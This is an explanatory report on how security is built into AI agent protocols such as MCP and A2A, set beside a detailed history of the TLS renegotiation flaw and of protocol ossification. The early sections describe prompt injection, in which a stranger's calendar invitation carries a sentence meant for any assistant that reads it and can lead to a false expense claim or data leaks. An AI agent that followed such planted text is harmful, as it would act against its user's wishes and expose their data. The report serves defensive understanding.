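# How security gets built into the standards that connect AI agents, or fails to

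## What are agent interoperability standards, and what would make one secure?

An agent interoperability standard is a published set of rules that AI agents follow to connect to outside software and to one another. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps towards a user's goal and carries them out, for example by searching files or sending messages. A shared standard lets one connector work with every service that follows it, so companies that build agents don't have to write a separate connector for each service their customers use.

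Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, identified four standards that had moved beyond the conceptual stage. The two best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025 so that one agent could hand a task to another. MCP has spread fast. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement of 28 July, its maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main code libraries. That figure overstates the number of users because automated systems download the same library repeatedly, but Anthropic reported the same day, in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), that millions of people used MCP connectors through its Claude assistant every day.

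The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is the open body that sets many of the internet's technical standards. *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a personal post on its site, argues that people's conversations with their own agents need little standardising, but that links from agent to tool and from agent to agent need more because they often join different organisations. The security problem also arises because the program at the other end of the link acts for someone else.

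### One request, followed through

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to file Tuesday's client lunch as an expense. The assistant has to check the calendar, which one company runs, to find out who came, and then file a claim with an expense service, which another company runs.

MCP calls the assistant application the host. The calendar company and the expense company each run a server, a program that offers tools such as "list events" or "create claim". The host contains a separate component, called a client, for its connection to each server. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) page makes the host responsible for permissions and consent, and specifies that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another. So the expense company should learn the date and cost of the lunch, but nothing about the employee's medical appointment on Wednesday.

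The exchange starts when each client asks its server for a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and inputs, and the host gives these to the language model along with the employee's request. The model picks "list events" and fills in Tuesday's date. The client sends the call, the calendar server answers, and the host adds the answer to the model's input. The model then picks "create claim" and fills in the amount and the guests. Before the client sends that call, the host should show the employee its contents and wait for approval.

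The assistant uses A2A if the employer's accounts department runs its own agent to rule on unusual claims. It first reads that agent's "agent card", a file in a standard format that lists what the agent can do. It then sends the agent a task and gets back a result, which the protocol calls an artifact. Anbiaee and colleagues write that the two agents can also exchange messages and partial results during the task. The accounts agent has its own model and tools, and the assistant's user may never learn how it used them.

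### Who relies on whom

Authentication establishes who a party is. For example, the expense server checks that a request comes from this employee's assistant. Authorization determines what that party may do, such as letting the assistant file claims but not approve them.

An access token is a string of characters that an application attaches to each request to show that it has permission. To get one, the assistant sends the employee to an authorization server, a service that the expense company designates. The employee logs in there and agrees to a list of permissions, and the authorization server gives the assistant a token. The assistant never sees the password. This process follows OAuth, the framework that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses for authorization. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) rules require each server to accept only tokens issued for it, so a calendar token should not give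 access to the expense account.

Encryption in transit scrambles messages between two machines so that nobody on the network between them can read the contents or change them unnoticed. The web uses a protocol called TLS for this.

Prompt injection is text in data that a model reads and then follows as if it were an instruction. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes inputs that trick a model into disregarding its original instructions, causing data leaks or unauthorised tool use. In the example, anyone who knows the employee's address can send a calendar invitation with a description that includes a sentence meant for any assistant that reads it.

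| Who relies | On whom | For what | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee | The assistant's maker | Asking before acting; keeping each company's data from the other | The maker's care |
| The employee | The authorization server | Naming the right application on the consent screen and granting no more than the employee agreed to | OAuth's rules |
| The assistant | The calendar server | Being the calendar company's real server | TLS |
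| The assistant | The calendar server | Returning events free of planted instructions | Nothing dependable |
| The expense server | The authorization server | Checking the employee before issuing a token | Token checks |
| The expense server | The assistant | Filing only what the employee wanted | The consent prompt, if the employee reads it |
| The assistant | The accounts agent | Being the right agent, and handling the claim discreetly | TLS and OAuth for identity; its operator's conduct for the rest |

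A valid token proves that the employee allowed the assistant to file claims, but not that the employee wanted this claim. The difference hardly matters with an ordinary app, because the app acts on the buttons the user presses. An assistant chooses its calls by reading text, some of which comes from strangers. A false claim can therefore go through even when the servers are genuine, the links are encrypted and the token is valid.

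Calling a standard secure therefore requires saying which attackers it is secure against. A standard can protect against an eavesdropper on the network, or a server that tries to reuse a token elsewhere, and still leave the employee exposed to an instruction planted in an invitation. A useful assessment identifies which attackers the standard's rules stop when everyone follows them, and which attackers they leave others to stop.

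### What a specification can require

A specification defines what a program must send and accept to take part in a protocol. Programmers who follow the same specification can write software that works together without coordinating with each other. Most internet specifications, including MCP's, mark the strength of each rule with capitalised words that Scott Bradner defined in RFC 2119, a 1997 IETF document. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a rule that an implementer may set aside for a good reason, after weighing the consequences. MAY and OPTIONAL mark something an implementer is free to include or leave out.

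Under the convention on the Model Context Protocol overview page, words such as "must" and "should" have formal force only in upper case. A later sentence on the page, that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", uses lower case, so by that convention it is a statement of principle. The rule with formal force is softer and says that implementers SHOULD build robust consent flows into their applications. The maintainers also concede there that MCP cannot enforce such principles at the protocol level. When a "create claim" request arrives, for example, the expense server has no way to check whether a person clicked "yes".

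Access control is treated similarly. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) site marks authorization as OPTIONAL, and servers that offer it over the web SHOULD follow the published scheme, which MCP developed over several versions. The scheme has many MUST requirements, including that a server accept only tokens issued for it, but they apply only if the server's author chooses to implement authorization.

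Developers often leave optional protections unused because the setup work and failed logins come immediately, while the benefit is an attack that never happens. Protections that both client and server must support are even harder to adopt, because a client that required them couldn't connect to servers that lacked them. Most developers therefore keep their tools' default settings.

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used security search engines to find 7,973 live MCP servers on the open internet. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools to anyone who connected, 29% relied on fixed keys, and about 30% used OAuth. The 40.55% figure somewhat overstates the danger, because most of the open servers the team examined were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive behind them.

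A smaller study shows the role of defaults more clearly. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tested 56 servers on Smithery, a commercial hosting platform that puts an OAuth login in front of every server it hosts, so developers don't have to choose protection themselves. None was open; 53 required credentials and three failed to connect. Among 20 servers hosted elsewhere, seven were open. The sample is small, and developers who care about security may prefer such a platform, as Sohail acknowledges.

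### How a rule gets written

At the IETF, anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, a working document that lapses after six months unless its authors renew it. If a problem attracts enough interest, its supporters hold a "birds of a feather" meeting to test whether it deserves a working group. The IETF's steering group then charters one. The working group adopts a draft and argues over it on a public mailing list until it reaches "rough consensus", which the chairs judge without a formal vote. The group then has a "last call" to raise remaining objections, and the whole IETF has another that lasts at least two weeks. The steering group reviews the draft, and an editor publishes it as an RFC, or Request for Comments. A published RFC is never rewritten, so changes need a new one.

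Agent protocols had only just entered this process in January 2026. The IETF post describes a first sketch of a charter and a side meeting in Montreal that 125 people attended in person and about as many joined online.

Every RFC must contain a Security Considerations section. Eric Rescorla and Brian Korver's RFC 3552, from 2003, sets out what belongs in it. Authors must state which attacks they considered, which they left out and why, and which still work against the protocol. They must consider at least eavesdropping, replayed messages, tampering and an attacker who sits between the two parties. The usual assumption in RFC 3552 is that the attacker controls the network but the machines at either end have not been compromised. That assumption suits the calendar and expense servers well enough, but it suits an assistant less well because a stranger's invitation can steer what the assistant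 does.

MCP's procedure is younger and quicker. In July 2025 the maintainers introduced the Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), modelled on the proposal systems of the Python and Rust programming languages (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* normally require a proposal to have a working group as sponsor and a prototype that reviewers can run. The Core Maintainers, who meet every two weeks, accept the proposal, reject it or send it back. After acceptance, the author writes the specification text. If the change affects behaviour that other programs can observe, the project also needs a conformance test, which checks whether software behaves as the specification requires.

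Authors must fill in the Security Implications section of every SEP, even if only to write that there are none. The Core Maintainers' acceptance criteria are a working prototype, clear benefit, community support, and fit with the roadmap and design principles, but they don't explicitly include security.

Finished changes are published together in a dated release. The maintainers froze the text of the current version on 21 May 2026 and gave developers ten weeks to test it against real workloads before publication on 28 July, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release-candidate post. The version is named 2026-07-28, after its publication date, and under the Model Context Protocol versioning rules that date changes only when a new text breaks compatibility with the old.

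### Where a fault can lie

When something goes wrong between the assistant and the expense service, the cause may be the specification, the software that implements it, or the way somebody deployed that software.

Suppose the specification lets an expense server identify each claim by a number but doesn't require the server to check who is asking for it. A server could then follow the text exactly and still show any logged-in employee a colleague's claims. This is a specification fault, so the owners of the text have to change it, and then every developer has to update their software and every operator has to install the update.

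Now suppose the specification does require a server to check that each token was issued for it, but the expense company's software checks only that the token is genuine and unexpired. A calendar token would then give access to the expense account. This is an implementation fault, which one supplier can repair, although everyone who installed the software still has to update it.

In a third version of the story, the text and the code are both sound. An administrator switches off the expense server's login for a test and forgets to switch it back on, leaving the server open to the whole internet. This is a deployment fault, and one person can fix it in a minute. Zhou and colleagues found a similar real case, in which a company had put a customer database meant for internal use online without any authentication. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers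 and addresses.

A good way to classify a fault is to ask whether a program that obeyed every MUST would still have it. The security company Mindgard asked this about MCP within days of the July release. Mindgard's *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026) covers Tasks, an extension that lets a server run a long job and gives the client an identifier for collecting the result later. Under the accepted SEP, servers MUST check, on every request about a task, that the client has permission to access it. The published extension includes the SEP's other three security points word for word but omits this one. The project's conformance file listed the rule but excluded it from testing, on the ground that the messages alone don't show whether a server made the check.

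Mindgard thought the omission was a copying error and reported it to the maintainers. The extension was still labeled a draft, and a careful developer would add the check without being told to. But unlike a bug in one server, a gap in the specification can leave every conforming server with the same flaw, and those servers can still pass their tests.

A fault in a specification can also become a fault in deployment. The first widely used version of MCP had no authentication mechanism, and the March 2025 version added OAuth. Yet the cloud security company Wiz reports in *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* that nearly all the exposed servers it found were still running the original version. Because the specification had already been fixed, the remaining fault was in each operator's deployment. Wiz looked only for exposed servers, so its finding can't be generalized to all MCP servers.

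## What did the TLS renegotiation flaw show about repairing a protocol in use?

TLS, which encrypts most web traffic, carried a fault in its specification for nearly thirteen years before anyone reported it. In August 2009 Marsh Ray and Steve Dispensa of PhoneFactor, a company that sold phone-based login checks, found that an attacker could insert text at the start of someone else's encrypted connection without either end detecting it.

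### A handshake inside a connection

A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which the client and server agree on keys and the server proves its identity with a certificate. The client can present a certificate too, though most web browsers never do. Renegotiation is a second handshake inside the existing connection, encrypted with the keys from the first. Either side can start it.

Renegotiation arrived in 1996 with version 3 of SSL, as TLS was then called. In their 2010 talk *History of the TLS Authentication Gap Bug*, Ray and Dispensa list three purposes for it: refreshing the keys, changing the encryption method, and asking the client for a certificate partway through a connection. The third was the most used. It let a site open its public pages to anyone and demand a certificate only when a visitor asked for a restricted page.

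RFC 5746, the IETF's repair, also contains the standard account of the flaw. Rescorla, Ray and colleagues (2010) explain that the new handshake was encrypted under the old one's keys, but nothing cryptographic tied the two together. An attacker who could intercept a victim's traffic could therefore connect to the server first, send some text, and then pass the victim's opening handshake through the same connection. The victim's software treated this as a first handshake, while the server treated it as an existing client renegotiating.

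Once that handshake finished, the victim and the server shared new keys, and the attacker could no longer read or alter anything. But the server already held text from the attacker, which it joined to the victim's messages and treated as coming from the same client. On the web, a browser sends a cookie, a string that shows the user has logged in, with each request. The attacker could write the beginning of a request and let the victim's browser complete it with the cookie. An expense site with this fault could have filed an attacker's claim in an employee's name.

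### From secret to public in a day

Ray and Dispensa took the flaw to a group of technology companies and standards bodies in September 2009, according to Dark Reading's *Serious SSL Vulnerability Found*. The group, called Project Mogul, planned to publish in 2010, once vendors had patches ready. On 4 November Martin Rex, an engineer at the software company SAP who was outside the group, described the same flaw on an IETF mailing list. A reader of the list then spread the news on Twitter, as BetaNews reported in *Indiscreet tweet trips awareness of Web SSL vulnerability*, and Ray and Dispensa went public. Weimer (2009), in *CVE-2009-3555 for TLS renegotiation MITM attacks*, argued that Rex deserved the credit for publishing first.

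During the private weeks, the group had agreed on how to repair the protocol, SC Magazine reported in *Serious vulnerability in SSL discovered*. So on the evening of 4 November, in *TLS renegotiation issue* (2009), Eric Rescorla could promise the IETF's TLS working group a draft for the next morning. The IETF had approved the text by 8 January 2010, and the RFC Editor announced it on 12 February, a hundred days after Rex's post.

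Site owners couldn't wait a hundred days. On 5 November, Ben Laurie released a patch in *Another Protocol Bites The Dust* (2009) that banned renegotiation altogether in OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library. Laurie wrote that anyone whose site depended on renegotiation would have to redesign it. Ray and Dispensa estimated that a ban would suit more than 95% of sites. For the others it broke important functions, including logins with smart cards, which hold a client certificate on a chip. Some organisations had issued millions of these cards.

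### Whose job was it?

Engineers disagreed at once about whether TLS was to blame. In *The TLS flaw that wasn't* (2009), on the blog ImperialViolet, Adam Langley pointed to an unusual web-server set-up. The server receives a request for a restricted page, renegotiates to get the client's certificate, and then runs the request that arrived before the certificate. In his view, the web server was at fault because it applied a new identity to data it had already received. Working group members debated the same question in replies to Rescorla's message, under the heading "TLS or HTTP issue?"

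Langley was right that such servers behaved badly, and Laurie called the same behaviour "incredibly bad design". But the flaw also affected connections that didn't use client certificates. Within weeks, a graduate student in Turkey had used it to steal Twitter login details, although ordinary Twitter users had no certificates (Goodin, 2012, *90% of popular SSL sites vulnerable to exploits, researchers find*).

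Ray and Dispensa made their case against TLS with a few lines of sample code that connect to a server, check that the certificate carries the right name, and send data. The code was safe under SSL version 2. The same code became vulnerable with version 3 because most TLS libraries handled renegotiation without telling the application, which left programmers little chance to defend against it. Ray and Dispensa found no online tutorial whose example code did everything correctly.

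Microsoft's *MS10-049* (2010), a post about its own patch, explains the general fault most clearly. Applications assumed that data arriving after a renegotiation came from the same client as the data before it. TLS didn't guarantee this, so the application protocol had to, and it was often poorly equipped to do so. According to Ray and Dispensa, the designers of renegotiation had expected identities to accumulate, so that an anonymous client could renegotiate and become a named one. TLS and the application each relied on the other to ensure that the client was still the same.

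Two email protocols, IMAP and SMTP, had the gap despite stricter rules. Rescorla and colleagues note that both require software to reset some of its state when a user logs in, which can limit the harm. But neither required a reset when TLS renegotiated, because nobody had thought of renegotiation as a change of identity.

The same division of labour can fail in any protocol that keeps a session open. Suppose an expense server checks an assistant's access token once, issues a session number, and then accepts any message that carries the number. The server depends on something else to ensure that whoever holds the number also held the token. MCP had its own sessions, with identifiers, until its maintainers removed them.

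### How the repair works

A TLS handshake ends with each side sending a "Finished" message, which contains a short check value calculated from the handshake's messages. The two sides can only produce matching values if they saw the same handshake. In the TLS versions of the time each value was 12 bytes long. RFC 5746 makes both sides keep these values and quote them in the next handshake:

1. In the first handshake of a connection, the client sends a new field called "renegotiation_info", left empty. An updated server sends an empty one back. Each side now knows that the other supports the repair.
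2. When the handshake ends, both sides save the client's check value and the server's.
3. If the client renegotiates, it puts its saved value in the field. The server compares this with its own copy and aborts if they differ.
4. The server replies with both saved values, 24 bytes in all. The client compares them with its copies and aborts if either differs.
5. Both sides replace the saved values with those from the new handshake, ready for another renegotiation.

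During an attack, the victim's software is making its first connection, so its field is empty. The server expects the value from the attacker's earlier handshake and aborts. Leaving the new field out of that earlier handshake doesn't help the attacker, because the server then marks the connection as one without the repair and must reject any later handshake on it that signals support for the repair.

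Ray and Dispensa describe two other designs that the group considered. One would have mixed the old keys into the new ones, perhaps by changing a single operation in the code. It failed because some sites kept their keys in dedicated security hardware whose interface couldn't do the calculation. The other would have used the old check value in calculating the new one. This was cleaner and needed no new fields, but it also changed the cryptographic calculations, so some sites couldn't have deployed it for years. The group chose a clumsier design, which takes a few hundred lines of code and requires both sides to update, because more people could install it.

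The repair added a new field to the TLS handshake. TLS programs are supposed to ignore fields they don't recognise, but some old servers broke off the handshake instead. RFC 5746 therefore lets a client replace the field with a made-up entry in its list of encryption methods, because old servers reliably skipped unknown entries there.

### When only one side has updated

An updated server can protect an old client from the attack described above by refusing to renegotiate with it, but an updated client can't protect itself this way when it connects to an old server. The attack looks to the client like a single normal handshake, and if the server doesn't return the new field, the client can't tell whether the server is vulnerable or has renegotiation switched off.

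The emergency patches of November 2009 made this worse. They protected the servers that installed them, but browsers could not tell that those servers were safe, as the security company Qualys pointed out in *Disabling SSL renegotiation is a crutch, not a fix* (2010). RFC 5746 requires even servers that never renegotiate to return the empty field so that clients can tell the server is safe, but servers needed another update to do this.

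Rescorla and colleagues conceded that no client behaviour could both guarantee security and keep every connection working during the changeover, so browser makers had to choose. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, proposed a setting that would refuse every server without the repair. In a March 2010 exchange on a Mozilla discussion list (Nigg and Engert, 2010), Eddy Nigg of the certificate company StartCom called the proposal a mistake. Microsoft's update had a "strict" mode that refused un-updated partners and a default "compatible" mode that accepted them. That default kept customers online, but it also meant that sites lost no visitors by ignoring the repair.

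### How fast servers adopted it

An updated client could do little alone, so the safety of most connections depended on servers. Ivan Ristic, who ran Qualys's SSL Labs project, conducted two large surveys of servers, *Internet SSL Survey 2010* and *State of SSL* (2011). In 2012, specialists from Qualys, Google and other firms set up SSL Pulse, a regular scan of popular sites, and Goodin reported its first results.

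| Survey | Servers tested | Secure renegotiation | Insecure | Both | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010, Ristic | 608,000, all kinds of site | 20.5% | 32.3% | under 0.1% | 47.2% |
| April 2011, Ristic | 1.2 million, all kinds of site | 52.4% | 25.8% | 2.0% | 19.8% |
| April 2011, Ristic | 300,000 popular sites | 41.1% | 35.0% | 1.9% | 22.1% |
| April 2012, Goodin | 200,000 popular sites | 72% | 13% | 1% | 14% |

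Fourteen months after the RFC appeared, more than a quarter of servers still allowed insecure renegotiation. Popular sites did worse than average, which Ristic found paradoxical, though they improved a good deal in the following year. The figures probably understate the problem slightly, because Qualys could test only for renegotiation that the client starts, not the kind that the server starts.

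Between the first two surveys, the share of servers with secure renegotiation rose by 32 points, but the share with insecure renegotiation fell by only about six. Most of the gain seems to have come from servers that previously offered no renegotiation. One likely reason is that administrators who had rushed to install the emergency patch also installed the proper one, while others installed neither. The 2011 survey used a larger and partly different set of servers, so the comparison is rough.

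Vendors caused some of the delay. Microsoft released its update in August 2010, and Ristic dates the last major vendor's patch to January 2011, almost a year after the RFC. Site owners then had to install the patches. Ristic told Dark Reading, in *One-Fourth Of SSL Websites At Risk*, that the patch turned on secure renegotiation automatically, so the sites still without it had not updated. Ray said that some sites fix a flaw right away and that adoption then trails off. Ristic saw no chance of persuading individual site owners, and wanted library developers to remove obsolete features and vendors to ship secure defaults. Smithery's MCP servers, which get a login by default, support the same advice.

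### The repair needed a repair

In 2014 Antoine Delignat-Lavaud, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Alfredo Pironti of Inria, a French research institute, and several colleagues published the triple handshake, an attack that bypassed RFC 5746. It depended on another feature, session resumption, which saves time by letting a returning client skip most of the handshake. Both sides store a "master secret" from the first visit and prove on the next that they still know it. About 90% of the servers in Ristic's 2010 survey used resumption.

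RFC 5746 assumed that the check values from a handshake belonged to only one connection. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Session Hash and Extended Master Secret Extension* (Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2015) explains why that was false. TLS calculated the master secret from a secret value that the two sides exchanged and a random number from each side, but not from the certificates. If a victim connected to a malicious server, that server could open its own connection to an honest one and relay these values, so that both connections had the same master secret.

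The second handshake was a resumption. It relied only on the master secret and did not identify either party, so its messages and check values were identical on both connections. The third handshake was a renegotiation in which the victim presented a client certificate. The values that RFC 5746 compares matched, so the honest server again attributed the attacker's earlier text to the victim.

The attack worked only if the victim visited the malicious server, both sides supported resumption, and the victim's browser accepted a change of certificate partway through a connection, as some browsers did. Rescorla and colleagues had warned in 2010 that a certificate could change during renegotiation and that this might surprise application developers. They suggested that TLS libraries offer an option to abort when this happened, but noted that turning it on for everyone could break programs that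 changed certificates for good reasons. Four years later, the triple handshake attack relied partly on browsers accepting such a change.

RFC 7627, published in September 2015, changed the calculation of the master secret. In simplified form, the old formula and the new one are:

```
old: master_secret = PRF(exchanged secret, "master secret",
                         client's random number + server's random number)

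new: master_secret = PRF(exchanged secret, "extended master secret",
                         session_hash)

session_hash = Hash(handshake messages so far)
```

PRF is a function that turns its inputs into key material that looks random. The session hash is a fingerprint of the handshake, including the certificates, up to the point where the client sends its part of the key exchange. A malicious server that substitutes its own certificate therefore gets a different master secret on each connection, and the attack fails at the first step. Bhargavan and colleagues point out that the SSH protocol already mixed a hash of its key exchange into its keys. The IETF could have borrowed the technique years earlier.

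Langley, who had doubted in 2009 that TLS was at fault, co-wrote this second repair with Ray and the Inria researchers. Like the first, it needed new software on both sides. If two parties resume a session that lacks the new master secret, renegotiation on that connection isn't secure, even when both support the first repair, RFC 5746. Administrators who had fully updated in 2010 therefore had to update again.

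TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in 2018 after researchers had checked its drafts with formal analysis, replaced renegotiation with separate, simpler messages. One refreshes the keys. Another lets a server ask for a client certificate late in a connection. The client's signature then covers the record of the original handshake, which ties the new identity to the connection from its start.

TLS 1.3 removed renegotiation, but many servers still run older versions that include it. At the end of 2024, only about 30% of mail servers supported TLS 1.3, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring service. The rest had to use older versions, in which safe renegotiation depends on both repairs.

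## Why do deployed protocols become hard to change?

The design of TLS 1.3 was largely settled by the middle of 2016, but the IETF didn't publish it until August 2018. Part of the delay came from equipment already on the internet that broke connections that used the new version. The designers got TLS 1.3 through this equipment by making it look like TLS 1.2.

Engineers use the term ossification for a protocol's loss of its ability to change because deployed equipment rejects anything unfamiliar. This can happen even when the specification provides for change, as TLS always had. Adam Langley compared it to a door whose hinge rusts shut because nobody opens it. In TLS, the trouble came from servers that mishandled unknown version numbers, network devices that expected traffic to look as it always had, and unused extension points, which are places where a specification leaves room for later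 additions.

### Servers that hung up

A TLS client used to begin by sending the newest version it supported, and the server was supposed to answer with the newest version that both supported. The numbering continues from SSL 3.0, so TLS 1.0 is 3.1 and TLS 1.2 is 3.3. A server that supported only TLS 1.2 should have answered 3.3 when it received 3.4, the number for TLS 1.3, but some servers disconnected instead.

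Nick Sullivan, in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*, a December 2017 post for the network company Cloudflare, explains why developers missed the mistake. The mistake had no effect until a new version came out and clients began sending a higher version number than the server knew. By then the faulty code was in use, and replacing it could take years.

Qualys' *TLS Version Intolerance in SSL Pulse* (2016) reports that some popular sites failed when its scanner offered them TLS versions that didn't exist yet. At the peak, about 12% of servers failed when offered TLS 1.3, and over 60% failed when offered an imaginary TLS 2. By July 2016, the TLS 1.3 failure rate had fallen to 3.2% of roughly 150,000 sites.

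Much of that improvement came from a change to the protocol rather than from repaired servers. TLS messages carried two version numbers, one for the protocol and one for the "record layer", the format that packages the data. Clients disagreed about what the record-layer number should be, and most failures came from that number. The designers of TLS 1.3 permanently set it to the value for TLS 1.0. In May 2015, Qualys changed its test to match, and the failure rate dropped sharply.

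### The fallback that attackers could trigger

Browser makers had faced the same problem with TLS 1.2. They could switch it on and break some sites, wait for site owners to repair their servers, or have the browser try again with an older version whenever a connection failed. TLS 1.2 had been out for a year and the servers were still faulty, so most chose to retry, first with TLS 1.1, then TLS 1.0, then SSL 3.

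But a browser can't tell a faulty server from an attacker who is interfering with the connection. Anyone on the network path could therefore make connections fail until two up-to-date parties settled on SSL 3. This is a downgrade, in which the parties use a weaker version than the strongest one they both support.

The risk seemed small while SSL 3 had no serious publicly known flaw. Then, in October 2014, Bodo Möller published POODLE, an attack that let someone on the network recover encrypted information from SSL 3 connections. Very few connections normally used SSL 3, but the fallback made the attack a threat to most of the web.

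Möller and Langley had proposed a remedy a few months earlier. A client that retries after a failure adds a made-up entry to its list of encryption methods, as the renegotiation repair had done. If the server supports a newer version than the client is now offering, the entry shows that the first attempt went wrong, and the server closes the connection. The IETF published the remedy as RFC 7507, but it works only if both client and server have been updated.

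Some members of the TLS working group disliked the proposal. In *Working Group Last Call for draft-ietf-tls-downgrade-scsv-00*, one asked whether it would prolong an insecure practice, and suggested publicly listing the faulty products to embarrass their makers into fixing them. Another expected some fallback to continue for a while regardless of what the group did. Someone argued in reply that the group had made the same mistake three times and that TLS 1.3 should negotiate versions differently.

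Browsers dropped SSL 3 at once, though Sullivan reports that over 10% of surveyed sites still supported it in late 2017. Firefox removed its fallback to older versions in 2015 and Chrome in 2016, after most of the servers that mishandled version negotiation had gone. The slide deck *TLS Version intolerance* quotes Langley's 2016 estimate that browsers had needed about 15 years to stop working around the problem. Langley expected TLS 1.3 to bring the workaround back.

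### Moving the version number

In 2016, many scans measured a failure rate of over 3% for TLS 1.3. Browser makers couldn't ship a version that broke so many sites, but they didn't want to restore the fallback to older versions so soon after the POODLE attack.

David Benjamin, an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, proposed leaving the old version field at 3.3 permanently and listing the supported versions in an extension, an optional field that older servers skip. Critics considered this a permanent hack. Supporters argued that almost everything else in TLS already worked through lists, with one side offering several options and the other choosing, and that those lists had caused far less trouble. A scan of the million most popular sites supported this argument, with 1.63% of servers rejecting an opening message that carried the new version number and 0.017% rejecting an otherwise identical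 message that carried the old one.

The working group adopted the change in the sixteenth draft. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current edition of the standard, still lists compatibility with faulty servers as a benefit of the new method.

### Devices in the middle

A middlebox is a device between client and server that inspects or alters traffic. Some only read the unencrypted parts of a handshake, for example to block certain websites. Others, common in large companies, decrypt the traffic, check it and encrypt it again. These need their own TLS software, which its developers often tested only against the traffic that existed at the time.

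In February 2017 Chrome and Firefox turned on a draft of TLS 1.3 for some users. Connections failed far more often than the engineers expected, and for some users TLS 1.3 failed on every site while TLS 1.2 worked. In October, Rescorla (2017) told the working group in *Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues* that the added failures in further tests ranged from minimal at Facebook to about 1.5% in Firefox and 3.4% in Chrome. The companies had different users and methods, which probably explains much of the spread.

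*Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment* (Rescorla, 2017) reports the cleanest experiment, which came in late November. About 160,000 copies of Firefox each tried to fetch the same Gmail file with TLS 1.2, with an undisguised draft of TLS 1.3 and with a disguised one. Each copy tried each version five times, in shuffled order, and a version counted as working if any attempt succeeded. The sample included only users with US English settings, because networks in some other places block Gmail.

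| Test | TLS 1.2 failures | TLS 1.3 failures, undisguised | TLS 1.3 failures, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Firefox to Cloudflare (Sullivan) | 2.2% | 3.9% | not tested |
| 2017, Chrome to Gmail (Sullivan) | 1.7% | 7.7% | not tested |
| Late 2017, Chrome (Sullivan) | 1.4% | not given | 1.2% |
| Late 2017, Firefox to Gmail (Rescorla) | 1.6% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Disguising TLS 1.3 removed the extra failures. In the Firefox experiment, the remaining difference in failure rate between TLS 1.2 and disguised TLS 1.3 was too small to distinguish from chance.

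### How the disguise works

The designers had removed several fields that TLS 1.3 no longer needed, and some middleboxes treated those fields as essential. Kyle Nekritz of Facebook suggested putting them back so that a TLS 1.3 handshake would resemble a TLS 1.2 one. In the final design, the two sides do the following:

1. The client writes 3.3, the number for TLS 1.2, in the old version field and lists the versions it really supports in the new extension.
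2. The client fills in a session identifier, as older clients did when they wanted to resume an earlier session. Here the identifier has no meaning, and the server copies it back.
3. The server also writes 3.3 in its version field and gives the real version in an extension.
4. Each side sends a "ChangeCipherSpec" message, which in TLS 1.2 announced that encryption was about to start. The other side ignores it.

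A resumed TLS 1.2 session was a good model for the TLS 1.3 handshake because the server sends no certificate and starts encrypting right after its opening reply. A TLS 1.3 server does send a certificate, but it encrypts everything after its opening reply, so the handshake looks to a middlebox like an ordinary resumption.

Rescorla called the changes "a bit annoying" but superficial, since they didn't affect the cryptography. However, they permanently complicate the standard. The 2026 edition still describes a compatibility mode for middleboxes, and every new TLS developer has to learn about messages that do nothing.

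Some products broke anyway. *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome* (Benjamin, 2017) described Canon printers whose web pages stopped loading because their TLS library used the number 40 for an experimental extension, and the draft of TLS 1.3 used the same number for the client's key material. The working group changed its number because few people update the software in a printer.

### Markers against downgrade

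TLS 1.3 also needed a way to detect downgrades that didn't depend on the browser signaling a retry. In TLS 1.2, the server's signature doesn't cover the version the client offered or its list of encryption methods, so an attacker could alter them without invalidating the signature. The signature does cover a random value that the server sends.

The designers of TLS 1.3 put a warning inside the server's random value, as the blog post *TLS version intolerance* (2016) explains. When a server that supports TLS 1.3 receives an offer of TLS 1.2 or lower, it sets the last eight bytes of that value to a fixed pattern that begins with the letters DOWNGRD. An old client treats these as random bytes. A client that offered TLS 1.3 recognises the pattern, treats it as a sign that someone altered its message, and aborts the connection.

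The pattern should have worked with all existing software, but Chrome's engineers found that some connections failed. Benjamin (2018), in *TLS 1.3 updates from Chrome*, traced the failures to corporate middleboxes from Cisco and Palo Alto Networks that copied the website's random value instead of generating their own. These devices used TLS 1.2 on both sides, so the website added the warning pattern to its random value, the device passed it on, and Chrome reported an attack. No version of TLS had ever allowed this copying, which also undermined the security analysis of the older versions.

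Google released TLS 1.3 in Chrome 70 in October 2018 with this check switched off. According to Chromium's *TLS 1.3* page, Chrome 72 was to apply it to sites with publicly trusted certificates, which company middleboxes can't use. In *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Benjamin, 2019), the team planned to extend it to all connections in March 2020 and let administrators opt out until that October. By then only about 0.01% of relevant connections would have failed. Benjamin had reported the fault to Cisco in December 2017, and Cisco had fixed it by August 2018, but the companies that owned the devices still had to install the update.

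### Keeping the joints moving

Benjamin also proposed a way to catch intolerant software early. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020), published as RFC 8701, reserves values that will never be assigned a meaning, such as 0x0A0A and 0x1A1A. A browser picks some at random and adds them to its lists of versions, encryption methods and extensions. Servers were already required to ignore unknown values, so a correct server carries on as normal. A faulty one fails the first time its developer tests it with that browser, when the fix takes a few minutes.

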